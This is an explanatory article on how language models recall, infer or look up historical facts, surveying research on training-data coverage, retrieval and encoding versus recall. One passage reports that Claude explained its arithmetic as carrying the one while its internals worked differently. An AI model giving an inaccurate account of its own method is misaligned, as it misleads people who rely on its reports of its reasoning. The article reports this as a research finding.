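# Recall, reasoning and training-data coverage in language models' answers to historical questions

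## What is the difference between recalling, inferring and looking up a historical answer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people often ask them about the past. A model can answer a historical question in three ways. It can recall the answer from what it learned in training, infer it from other facts or evidence, or look it up in a document that a search tool or the user has provided. All three can produce the same answer, but they fail for different reasons.

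The Union of Lublin is a convenient example. In 1569 the Kingdom of Poland and the Grand Duchy of Lithuania, which had shared a ruler for much of the previous two centuries, merged into a single state, the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. The year is easy to find and check, unlike much of the history around it.

### How training leaves a fact in the weights

A model starts out as a very large set of numbers, its weights, with random values. Training runs the model through a training corpus, the collection of text from which it learns to predict the next word. At each point in the text the model gives every possible next word a probability. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the word that really follows, then shifts the weights very slightly so that this word would score higher next time. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference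 doesn't matter here.)

Suppose the training corpus contains a sentence that dates the Union of Lublin to 1569. When an untrained model predicts the year in that sentence, it spreads its probability over thousands of candidates. Training then makes "1569" slightly more likely by adjusting the model's weights, since the model has no table of dates in which to enter it.

A language model usually learns little from seeing a fact once. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects, including a government of Mars, into the training data of an open model and tracked the probability of the correct words step by step. They describe learning as a series of small gains, each followed by some forgetting as training moves on to other text. If a fact reappears before the last gain has faded,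 the model can build on what remains.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, compare a model's learning to lossy compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding detail. They also distinguish memorisation, which only lets a model complete a sentence it has seen, from knowledge, which does not depend on the original wording. A model that knows the date of the Union can use it in a sentence it has never seen.

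Researchers have a partial picture of what happens inside a model when it recalls something. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, took apart two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, that are tiny by present standards, and found three steps:

1. As the model processes the name of the subject, its early layers call up many attributes associated with that name.
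2. Information about the relation in question (owner, birthplace, year) travels to the position where the model must produce its answer.
3. Later layers use the relation to pick one attribute out of the many.

On this account, "Union of Lublin" would bring up Poland, Lithuania, a king and some dates, and "in what year" would select among them. The associations are loose. The words that Geva and colleagues read out of GPT-2 for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. A model could therefore produce an answer that is closely related to the correct one but still wrong.

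Parametric knowledge usually means what a model can produce from its weights alone. Researchers measure it with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without search or supplied text. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named this task in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, by analogy with a student who has to study everything before an exam. They also pointed out that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

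Two further terms, encoding and recall, come from the study of human memory. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it learned it, for instance by continuing an encyclopedia article that is cut off just before a date. The model recalls an encoded fact when it produces it in answer to a question. A wrong answer may therefore mean either that the fact was not encoded or that the model encoded it but failed to recall it.

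### What thinking adds

Many current models can write intermediate text, called thinking, before their final answer. The term applies whether the user asked the model to reason step by step or the developer trained it to do so unprompted. Users can switch thinking on and off in some models.

Thinking before answering is most obviously useful for a multi-hop question, whose answer requires combining two or more facts. The model writes down each fact, then puts them together. But thinking can also help a model recall a single fact, and *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations. One is that producing more text gives the model more computation before it commits to an answer, whatever the text contains. The other, which the paper calls factual priming, is that writing down related facts builds a context in which the model can more easily produce the wanted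 fact. People do much the same when they try to remember someone's name by going over where they met.

In the Lublin case, a model might first write that the king was Sigismund Augustus, that he had no heir, and that the parliament (the sejm) met in Lublin that winter, and only then give the year. This is still recall, because the model doesn't derive 1569 from any of these facts. But the model generates the facts itself, and if one is false, it becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

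So the presence of thinking is poor evidence that a model has inferred its answer, and reading the thinking isn't enough to find out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59. Asked for its method, Claude said it had carried the one, as children are taught to do. Internally, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. A model's account of its method may be an imitation of how people explain theirs.

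### What retrieval adds

Retrieval means fetching documents for the model to read before it answers. Typically, the model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds text from those pages to the model's input beside the question. The model's weights do not change. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) compares this to an open-book exam, with Wikipedia or web pages as the book.

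Reading comprehension is an easier version of looking up a historical answer, because the model is given the passage that contains the answer and doesn't have to search for it. Passages still differ in how much they help. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares a passage from the model's own training corpus to a textbook, and a passage tailored to the question to the answer booklet.

A supplied document can give a model a fact it never learned, but it can also introduce an error or a claim that other sources contradict. *Union of Lublin* (Wajs, 2018), a booklet from the Warsaw archive that holds the surviving act of union, dates the end of the sejm to 11 August 1569. *Unia Lubelska* (Fatyga and Jop, 2019), an exhibition catalogue from the State Archive in Lublin, gives 12 August. Both are by professional archivists. A system that retrieves only one of them will report one date with no sign that the other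 exists.

### One question in three forms

When a language model has search switched off, answering the question "In what year was the Union of Lublin concluded?" calls for recall. The answer is 1569.

A model might be asked whether the Union of Lublin was concluded before or after the Battle of Lepanto, where a league of Christian states defeated the Ottoman fleet in October 1571. It can recall the dates of the two events, 1569 and 1571, and infer from them that the Union came first. Its weights need not store the order of the two events as a separate fact.

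The final form of the question comes with a passage that gives both dates. The model has to read the dates from the passage and see which is earlier, a comparison almost any model should manage. If the passage gave only the date of the Union, the model would have to read one date and recall the other.

That is how the three forms are supposed to work. A correct answer does not show that they worked that way.

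Even a comparison between a Polish treaty and a battle off the coast of Greece may already have been in the training text. Wajs's online booklet includes a timeline that lists the Union two entries before Lepanto, and a model that had learned from such a list could simply repeat the sequence. Anthropic makes the same point with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A model might combine "Dallas is in Texas" with "the capital of Texas is Austin", or it might have seen that question and its answer in training. The researchers found the intermediate step about Texas by looking inside the model, and they could not have identified it from the answer "Austin" alone. Testers call it contamination when test questions or their answers appear in the training corpus, and it makes inference hard to measure.

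A model can also answer correctly by luck. The question has two possible answers, so a model that knows nothing about either event will be right half the time. If a model can settle a share *k* of such questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A model that can settle only half of them therefore has an expected score of 75%.

A model can also answer correctly from wrong or incomplete information. Poland and Lithuania concluded several unions, and a model that confused the Union of Lublin with the Union of Horodło of 1413 would still answer "before". So would a model that only vaguely associated Lublin with the 1560s and Lepanto with the 1570s. Neither model could answer the first question correctly.

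The first question isn't a pure test of recall either. A model that hasn't stored the year of the Union might recall that the sejm that agreed to it sat from January to August 1569, and infer the year from that. Calderon and colleagues measure encoding with thinking switched off, because a model that is free to think may reach a fact it has not stored through "multi-hop reasoning or educated guessing". In the third question, a model that already knows both dates can answer without using the passage.

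### Two senses of inference

So far, "inference" has meant only combining known facts into an answer that follows from them. For example, if the Union of Lublin dates from 1569 and the Battle of Lepanto from 1571, the Union must have come first.

Historians mean something wider by inference. They draw conclusions of varying probability from evidence that is indirect, incomplete or partisan. For example, Fatyga and Jop describe a manuscript called "Nowiny Lubelskie" (News from Lublin), which covers three days of the sejm, 4 to 6 March 1569. Many of the Lithuanian lords had just left Lublin in protest, and an unnamed author wrote the report to keep them informed. The author quotes pleas to the king to postpone the union and remarks, with some sarcasm, that certain envoys from the border region of Podlasie had been visiting the castle and receiving money for their food. Fatyga and Jop conclude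 that opposition to the union was strong, but that the Podlasie nobles gave in to Polish influence sooner than the Lithuanian magnates did.

That reading seems reasonable, but it does not follow from the text in the way that "before" follows from two dates. The author was writing for the losing side, whose members may have liked to hear that the waverers had sold themselves, and three days is a small part of a sejm that lasted seven months. A historian has to decide how far to trust the remark about the food money, look for other sources that bear on it, and say how confident they are in the conclusion. Sometimes there is much less evidence, as with the Lublin archive's copy of the sejm's resolutions, which an unknown person made in the first half of the nineteenth century. Fatyga and Jop suppose that the text mattered to someone who perhaps still remembered the old Commonwealth, which no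 longer existed by then, but they have little to support this besides the copy's existence and its date.

A model that is good at narrow inference is not necessarily good at wide inference. It is also hard to tell from an answer alone whether the model inferred it or recalled it. Fatyga and Jop have published their reading of the "Nowiny", so a model could give a sensible account of the manuscript by repeating theirs.

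### Why national history is a useful test

Coverage is the amount of text in the training corpus about a given event, person, place or country. It varies enormously within the history of a single nation, and often within a single event.

The year of the Union of Lublin is in encyclopedias in many languages, and UNESCO added the act to its Memory of the World register in 2017. The king's confirmation of 4 July 1569 is less famous. Other details are less widely known still and mainly interest people in Lublin. There were two services, a mass in the castle chapel on 29 June and a thanksgiving in the Dominican church on 1 July, to which the king rode through a downpour. A participant named Piotr Jeżewski scratched a note recording the union into the chapel wall. The least known details are in records that few people other than specialists open. The Warsaw archive keeps a register of the daily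 allowances paid to the Polish envoys. The Lublin archive has three books of proceedings, with hundreds of cases, from the court that sat alongside the sejm. Fatyga and Jop describe these books as exceptional in the whole country.

Facts of the last sort belong to the long tail, the many facts that each appear in very few documents. Some are in no document that a training corpus could contain. A model may well have learned from the catalogue that the court books exist, yet be unable to recall any verdict in them. Reasoning for longer would not help, and a web search would help only if somebody had transcribed the pages and put them online. The range of records available online can grow. Naczelny Dyrektor Archiwów Państwowych's *Sprawozdanie z działalności Archiwów Państwowych w 2024 roku* (2025), the annual report of Poland's state archives, describes a joint project with archives in Ukraine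 and the Baltic states. One aim is to digitise their holdings and publish them online.

This range lets a tester ask about one country, one period, or even one summer, and vary mostly how much has been written about each fact. The questions never match perfectly, because obscure facts tend to differ from famous ones in other ways. They are more often about minor people and more often available in only one language. But they match more closely than a question about Lublin and one about chemistry or football would, and a historian can check most of the answers against a printed source.

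## How does the amount of training text about an event affect recall of it?

A model is more likely to recall a fact if many documents in its training corpus bear on it. It is less obvious how much each extra document helps, or whether the documents themselves cause the better recall. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) was among the first studies to examine both questions with real training corpora, and later studies still build on it.

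### Counting the documents

Kandpal and colleagues took their questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. One of their examples asks in what city the poet Dante was born. Their method has four steps:

1. A program called an entity linker goes through every document in the corpus and records which people, places and things it mentions. Different names for the same thing get the same identifier, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one poet.
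2. The program does the same for the question and its accepted answers, which gives Dante and Florence. If a question mentions several things, the researchers keep whichever appears alongside the answer in the most documents.
3. They count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and call these the relevant documents.
4. They group the questions by that count (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and plot the model's accuracy for each group.

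Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The researchers dropped any question with a count of zero because they thought a linking error was the most likely cause.

The researchers tested two families of models with public training corpora. GPT-Neo and its relatives range from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM models from 560 million to 176 billion. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) The researchers also tested GPT-3, but had to estimate its counts from a different corpus because OpenAI has not published the real one. Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, followed by the test question, and the models could not look anything up. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

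Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in every model. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest.

Counting only documents that mention both entities matters. The number of documents that mention Dante, or that mention Florence, also predicts accuracy over the whole set of questions, because famous things tend to appear alongside other famous things. But Kandpal and colleagues found that neither count predicted accuracy among questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents. A model trained on plenty of text about a country and about one of its generals can still be unable to connect the general with a particular battle.

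*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) supports this with measurements from inside the model. It scores how closely a model represents a relation, such as that between a country and its largest city, as a single linear mapping. The score had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the pretraining data, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the answer.

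### What ten times as many documents would buy

In January 1564, a Lithuanian army defeated a Muscovite one near the river Ula, in what is now Belarus. Suppose a test asks who commanded the Lithuanians (Mikołaj Radziwiłł "the Red"). For illustration, assume that 10 documents in the corpus mention both the battle and Radziwiłł.

The results for the largest BLOOM give a rough slope. Going from 10 documents to 10,000 means multiplying by ten three times, and accuracy rises by about 30 points along the way, so each tenfold increase is worth about 10 points. With *n* relevant documents, the expected accuracy is:

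25% + 10 points × log₁₀(*n*/10)

If the corpus had 100 documents on Radziwiłł at Ula instead of 10, the model would answer about 35% of questions like this one correctly instead of 25%. Going from 10 documents to 20 would add only 3 points. After the first 100 documents, the next ten-point gain would take 900 more, and the one after that 9,000 more.

This is an average over many questions, and it comes from drawing a straight line between two points for a model that is now four years old. Still, a recent study of very different facts arrives at a similar slope. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. They had no access to the training corpora, so they used the number of scholarly works on each topic as a stand-in for coverage. To 16 of the models they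 fitted this curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The curve is steepest in the middle, where its slope is a quarter of the coefficient, so a tenfold rise in coverage adds at most 0.46/4, or about 12 points on a scale of 100. It adds less for topics where the quality of the model's answers is already high or very low. Size and coverage together account for 60% of the variation in quality.

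### Do the documents themselves make the difference?

Questions about rare facts are not harder to understand than other questions. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with the human annotators of Natural Questions, who could see the relevant text as they answered. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, perhaps because these tend to be simple questions whose answers come from short articles. The facts could still be harder to memorise.

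The researchers got more direct evidence by retraining a model. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

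This is good evidence that the documents matter, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model had less training text of every kind. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30%, would have shown how much of the drop came from the smaller training set alone. The experiment also could show little about rare facts. The first model seldom recalled them, so deleting their few documents could cause only a small drop.

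An experiment with invented facts is more informative about events that appear rarely in training text. For *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) wrote biographies of imaginary people with six attributes each, such as birth date and employer. They included some people's biographies once and others' up to 256 times in a model's training data, mixed with ordinary web text. Because they assigned people to repetition levels in rotation, the common facts differed from the rare ones only in how often they appeared. The model rarely learned a fact that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the rise in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

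That is a much steeper rise than BLOOM's ten points per tenfold increase, probably because these biographies all state their facts outright, in one of five standard wordings. Real facts differ in how clearly they are stated and how much the wording varies, and averaging over easy and difficult facts flattens the curve. The threshold of eight should not carry over to commercial models, since this model had only about 42 million parameters. *On Linear Representations* compares only three models, but the two larger ones needed far fewer exposures than the smallest.

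### What a document count leaves out

A document can mention both entities without stating the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% had some relevant information, and the remaining 40% had none. At that rate, only three or four of the ten documents about Ula would name Radziwiłł as the commander. The others might be family histories that mention him and the battle on different pages. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts only sentences that contain both entities. This should exclude the family histories, but it will also exclude an article that names the battle in one sentence and its commander in the next.

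Counting documents by searching for an event's name can also miss relevant texts and include irrelevant ones. Historians call the battle of 1564 both Ula and Chashniki, and Chashniki was also the site of a battle during Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. A search for "Ula" misses texts that use only the other name, and a search for "Chashniki" also returns texts about the 1812 battle. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by annotating mentions of entities throughout English Wikipedia, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team", and training 12 small models on it. Their index was better than name searches at finding relevant text for 66% to 80% of entities. As they retrieved more results, the precision of name searches fell as low as 27%, while the index's precision stayed above 97%.

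The annotations also showed that models learn a fact better from text that names the entities explicitly. A model may learn less than the length suggests from a chapter that names Radziwiłł once and then calls him "the hetman". Recall also depends on the name used in the question. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose with both the frequency of the entity and the frequency of the particular name in the question.

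The counts for BLOOM cover only the English part of its corpus, although the model was trained on many languages. Most writing about Ula is probably in Polish, Lithuanian, Belarusian or Russian. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds the usual link between frequency and recall in 12 languages, but also that models get many facts right in languages where those facts are rare, mainly by carrying them over from another language.

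A document's quality affects how often a model is trained on it. Pan, Lu and colleagues note in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) that developers filter web text before training and often repeat sources they trust, such as Wikipedia. An encyclopedia article about Ula may therefore be used several times in training and an amateur's page not at all, even though each counts as one document.

Repetition can improve recall of trained examples without improving performance on new ones. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to name the right web page for a search query. After 16 exposures to each pair of query and page, a model of 0.6 billion parameters ranked the right page first for 67% of the trained queries, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model did after two exposures. But with repetition, the smaller model's score on new queries fell from 17.9% to 14.5%. Similarly, if ten websites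 copy the same paragraph about Ula, the model may learn the paragraph well and still have trouble with a question that uses different words.

Varied wording in the training text helps a model learn a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares repeating one sentence with training on restatements, questions and consequences of the same fact. The models trained only on the repeated sentence did much worse on questions that required them to use the fact. The wording of text about other facts also matters. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model trained on a set of facts only as plain statements could produce none of them when the prompt took the form of a list. When the researchers rewrote a fifth of the training facts as requests, but left the tested facts as statements and the number of texts about them unchanged, the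 model produced 74% of the tested facts.

A document count also doesn't show when the model saw each document. Chang and colleagues found that models partly forget a fact between exposures, so ten documents spread through training should affect recall differently from ten in a row. *When to Review* (2026) gave two versions of a small model the same amount of review of old material, at random for one and on a schedule for the other. The scheduled version scored 23.8 points higher on the old knowledge. Numerical precision during training matters too. Lu and Zhang found that a model trained with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but save computing power, needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall as one trained with 16-bit numbers.

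With this much noise, a document count is useful for comparing large groups of facts whose coverage differs by a factor of ten or more, but it is a poor predictor of whether a model knows a particular fact, such as who commanded at Ula.

### When the answer is not in the corpus

Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero, so they could not see how a model responds when its training text never contained the answer. *NanoKnow* tests this case using nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, a public, searchable corpus of 97 million web documents.

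*NanoKnow* uses 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, a keyword search fetches the 100 best-matching documents and a program looks for the answer in them. A language model then checks whether the text around each match answers the question, because a document can contain the answer's words by coincidence. For a question about who won the previous year's women's college basketball championship, the search found the answer, South Carolina, in a report of another team's defeat. The answer appeared in the fetched documents for 73.9% of the Natural Questions set, but only 66.2% of the set passed the final check. For SQuAD, the figures were 78.9% and 70.9%. *NanoKnow* calls the questions that passed "supported" and the rest "unsupported".

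On unsupported questions, the 1.9-billion-parameter model was right 0.8% of the time for Natural Questions and 1.5% for SQuAD. On supported questions it did far better, as did the slightly larger models. The ranges below cover several versions of each size:

| Model size (parameters) | Natural Questions, closed-book | SQuAD, closed-book | Natural Questions, with passage | SQuAD, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
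| 0.56 billion | 0.3–0.4% | 0.3–0.5% | 2.1–2.8% | 1.6–2.2% |
| 1.9 billion | 19.6–19.8% | 11.4–12.2% | 46.8–51.6% | 46.5–48.3% |
| 2.2 billion | 23.9–25.0% | 14.1–16.7% | 47.9–50.3% | 47.6–51.2% |

These models almost never answered a question correctly unless the corpus contained the answer, and even then they usually failed. They failed partly because most of the questions the corpus could answer had answers that appeared in few documents. Accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in 1 to 5.

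*NanoKnow* suggests that the smallest models lack the capacity to memorise. But they scored under 3% even when given a passage containing the answer, so they may just be bad at answering questions. The unsupported questions also differ in kind from the supported ones, since an educational corpus contains little about soap-opera casts or pop songs. A larger model might also infer some answers it had never read, which these small models evidently could not do.

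### When the documents disagree

Archivists disagree by a day about when the sejm at Lublin ended. A test that accepts only one answer cannot show whether a model can recall both dates. Pan and colleagues built ElephantBench for such cases. Each of its 1,094 questions has at least two documented answers.

Researchers began with web documents that a standard quality filter rejects, and used language models to find pairs of documents that contradict each other. From 4,127 contradictions they generated 8,254 questions. They kept a question only if independent sources backed each answer and human reviewers approved it. They asked 32 models the questions without search, and told each model to give every value it could recall if reputable sources disagreed.

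The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions, gave one account for 45.3%, and failed outright on 2.4%. The strongest models almost always recall something about these facts, but about half the time they give only one of the two accounts.

Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a public web corpus supported each account, excluding those they had used to write the questions. They then estimated the effect of each account's coverage while holding the other's constant. An increase of one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) in coverage of the less-covered account was associated with a 15.1-point rise in complete answers, nearly all of it from answers that would otherwise have been partial. The same increase for the better-covered account was associated with 10.2 points fewer failures but also 4.0 points fewer complete answers. More text about the better-covered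 account seems to help a model give at least a partial answer, but doesn't seem to help it mention the other account.

The history questions differed in how often models gave both of two alternative answers. Asked when Mary Leakey discovered the fossil footprints at Laetoli in Tanzania, 25 of the 32 models gave either 1975 or 1978, none gave both, and seven gave neither. Asked for estimates of the deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic, 30 gave both 50 million and 100 million. Writers on the pandemic often quote the two figures together, so a model can learn both from a single document. Counting the texts that give each figure separately does not show how often the figures appear together.

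Thinking raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the smallest models. One of these gave 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year and mentioned 1817 as an alternative when thinking was off, but gave only 1818 when it was on.

These findings are associations, because the developers of most of the models do not disclose their training corpora, and the public corpus may differ from them. ElephantBench also tests whether a model knows what sources report, which isn't always what happened. For example, Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, but the test also expects 27 August, the date of her baptism. The subjects are often well known, and in many cases only the second account is in the long tail.

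### Has the 2022 extrapolation held up?

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to master rare facts. On questions from Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98). They extended this line to the accuracy of human annotators, or of a strong system built for the task, and got more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives a figure of one quadrillion (10¹⁵), a thousand times smaller, so the estimate is evidently imprecise.

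They did not expect more text to solve the problem either. At the slope worked out above, five times as many documents would add about 7 points. Different corpora also tend to have the same gaps. When the researchers ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) also found uneven coverage of countries. It counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in one open corpus, and a few, such as the United States and France, were mentioned far more often than the rest.

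Recent evidence supports the straight-line relationship between factual recall and the logarithm of model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,300 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 points. Newer models knew barely more than older ones of the same size. Li estimates the gain at 0.13 points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there may have been no gain at all. On reasoning tests, however, earlier work cited by Li found that small models catch up with large ones very quickly. Better training methods have evidently improved reasoning much more than they have increased the number of facts a model of a given size can hold.

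The figure of 10¹⁸ looks much weaker because Li's slope depends heavily on how obscure the facts are. A tenfold increase in model size adds 29.7 points at the fourth level of obscurity, 7.7 at the sixth and only 2.2 at the seventh. If those trends continued, gaining 50 points would take a model about 50 times larger at the fourth level, about three million times larger at the sixth and about 5 × 10²² times larger at the seventh.

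The lines probably should not be extended. Li describes recall at each level as an S-curve, in which accuracy stays low while models are too small, climbs steeply, then levels off. A straight line through the bottom of such a curve will greatly overstate the size a model needs, which may be what went wrong in 2022. GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, answered 67% of the sixth-level questions. The strongest models answered only about 22% to 28% of the seventh-level questions, some of them by guessing. But Li defined the levels partly by which models could answer the questions, so the top level was bound to be difficult.

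Smith and colleagues offer a newer extrapolation from their own S-curve. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 for references on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 for references on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school topic. (The printed coefficients give closer to 33 trillion.) Fifty trillion is roughly 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 20,000 times smaller than the 2022 estimate. Both estimates are extrapolations, and they concern different tasks, but somebody might build a model with 50 trillion parameters.

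The 2022 paper was therefore right that recall of rare facts improves slowly as models get larger, but very probably wrong about how much larger they would need to be. Increasing size may also not be the only way to improve recall, since strong models store some rare facts that they fail to produce when asked.

### Supplying the passage instead

Kandpal and colleagues found a remedy that needs less compute than a larger model. For each question in the Natural Questions dataset, they gave the GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. The models also did better on questions with fewer relevant training documents, which reversed their usual pattern and matched that of the human annotators.

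In *NanoKnow*, too, giving the 1.9-billion-parameter models a passage containing the answer more than doubled their accuracy. Even with the passage, they were more accurate when the answer was also in their training corpus. Irrelevant passages lowered accuracy. On SQuAD, adding four of them between the right passage and the question cut one model's accuracy from 55% to 37%, as judged by another language model.

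When Kandpal and colleagues instead used an ordinary keyword search of Wikipedia and gave the models the top three paragraphs, the models still scored higher at every level of coverage than they had without retrieved text, with the largest gains on rare facts. But the search found the answer less often when few training documents covered the fact, although the effect was mild in this test, where the answers came from Wikipedia.

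## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing or only hard to reach?

A model that names the wrong commander at Ula may not have stored the fact (a failure of encoding), or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it (a failure of recall). Kandpal and colleagues could not separate these cases because they compared document counts only with whether answers were right or wrong. Supplying a missing fact takes more training text, a larger model or a search, while a model may be able to retrieve a stored fact by reasoning before it answers.

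Calderon and colleagues test each fact in ten ways to try to tell whether a model lacks it or has stored it but can't reach it. Their paper's title compares the first case to empty shelves and the second to lost keys.

### Ten tasks for one fact

Two tasks test whether a model has encoded a fact. Suppose the opening paragraph of an encyclopedia article about Ula says that Mikołaj Radziwiłł "the Red" commanded the Lithuanians (this example is not in the benchmark). In the first task, the model receives the article up to the point where Radziwiłł's name should appear and has to continue it. A chat model may write a reasonable continuation that never mentions the commander, so the second task gives it the same text with a question about the commander in place of the unfinished sentence.

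Four more tasks test whether the model knows the fact without being shown the article. Two are direct questions that ask, in different words, who commanded the Lithuanians. The other two are reverse questions that name the commander and ask for the battle, such as "Which battle did Mikołaj Radziwiłł 'the Red' win against a Muscovite army in January 1564?" The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

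A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it does every task eight times, and another language model marks the results. The grade for a question *q* is:

g(*q*) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The grade excludes partly correct answers and refusals. If five answers were Radziwiłł the Red, two were Jan Karol Chodkiewicz (a more famous Lithuanian commander of a later generation) and one was only "a Radziwiłł", the grade would be 5/7, or 0.71.

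A model has encoded the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It knows the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues measure knowledge with thinking off and again with thinking on, which gives five possible profiles:

- Direct recall: the model can complete the article, and it answers all four questions without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model can complete the article, but it answers all four questions only if it thinks first.
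- Recall failure: the model can complete the article, but even with thinking it gets at least one of the four questions wrong.
- Encoding failure: the model cannot complete the article and does not know the fact, with or without thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model cannot complete the article but answers all four questions after thinking. It might have reasoned that Radziwiłł was then grand hetman, Lithuania's chief military commander, and so probably led the army. The same reasoning would fail for a battle in which a deputy commanded.

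The last profile may also include facts that the model had stored but that the encoding tasks missed.

### What 13 models had stored

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A language model chose facts that seemed hard to guess from the preceding text and wrote the questions. It then used Google Search to discard any that had more than one answer. The researchers reviewed by hand the 237 facts that were hardest for the strongest models, and removed 43.

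The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and 27B and 1B stand for 27 billion and one billion parameters.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
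| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. When the models answered without thinking, however, the facts they had encoded but failed to recall made up 26% of all the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.

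Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger mostly improves encoding. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose with model size from 13% to 32% of facts, but the larger model had also encoded many more facts that it could fail to recall. Direct recall rose from about 6% of encoded facts in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 47% in the largest, so size seems to help with recall as well as encoding.

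Rare facts differed from popular ones mainly in recall. The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. GPT-5 had encoded about 91% of the rare facts and 98% of the popular ones, a gap of 7.6 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled about 53% of the rare ones and 78% of the popular ones, a gap of 24.9 points.

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts that GPT-5 recalled directly, about 48% for rare facts and 77% for popular ones. If GPT-5 had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but still recalled 53% of those it encoded, its direct recall of rare facts would have risen only from 48% to 52%.

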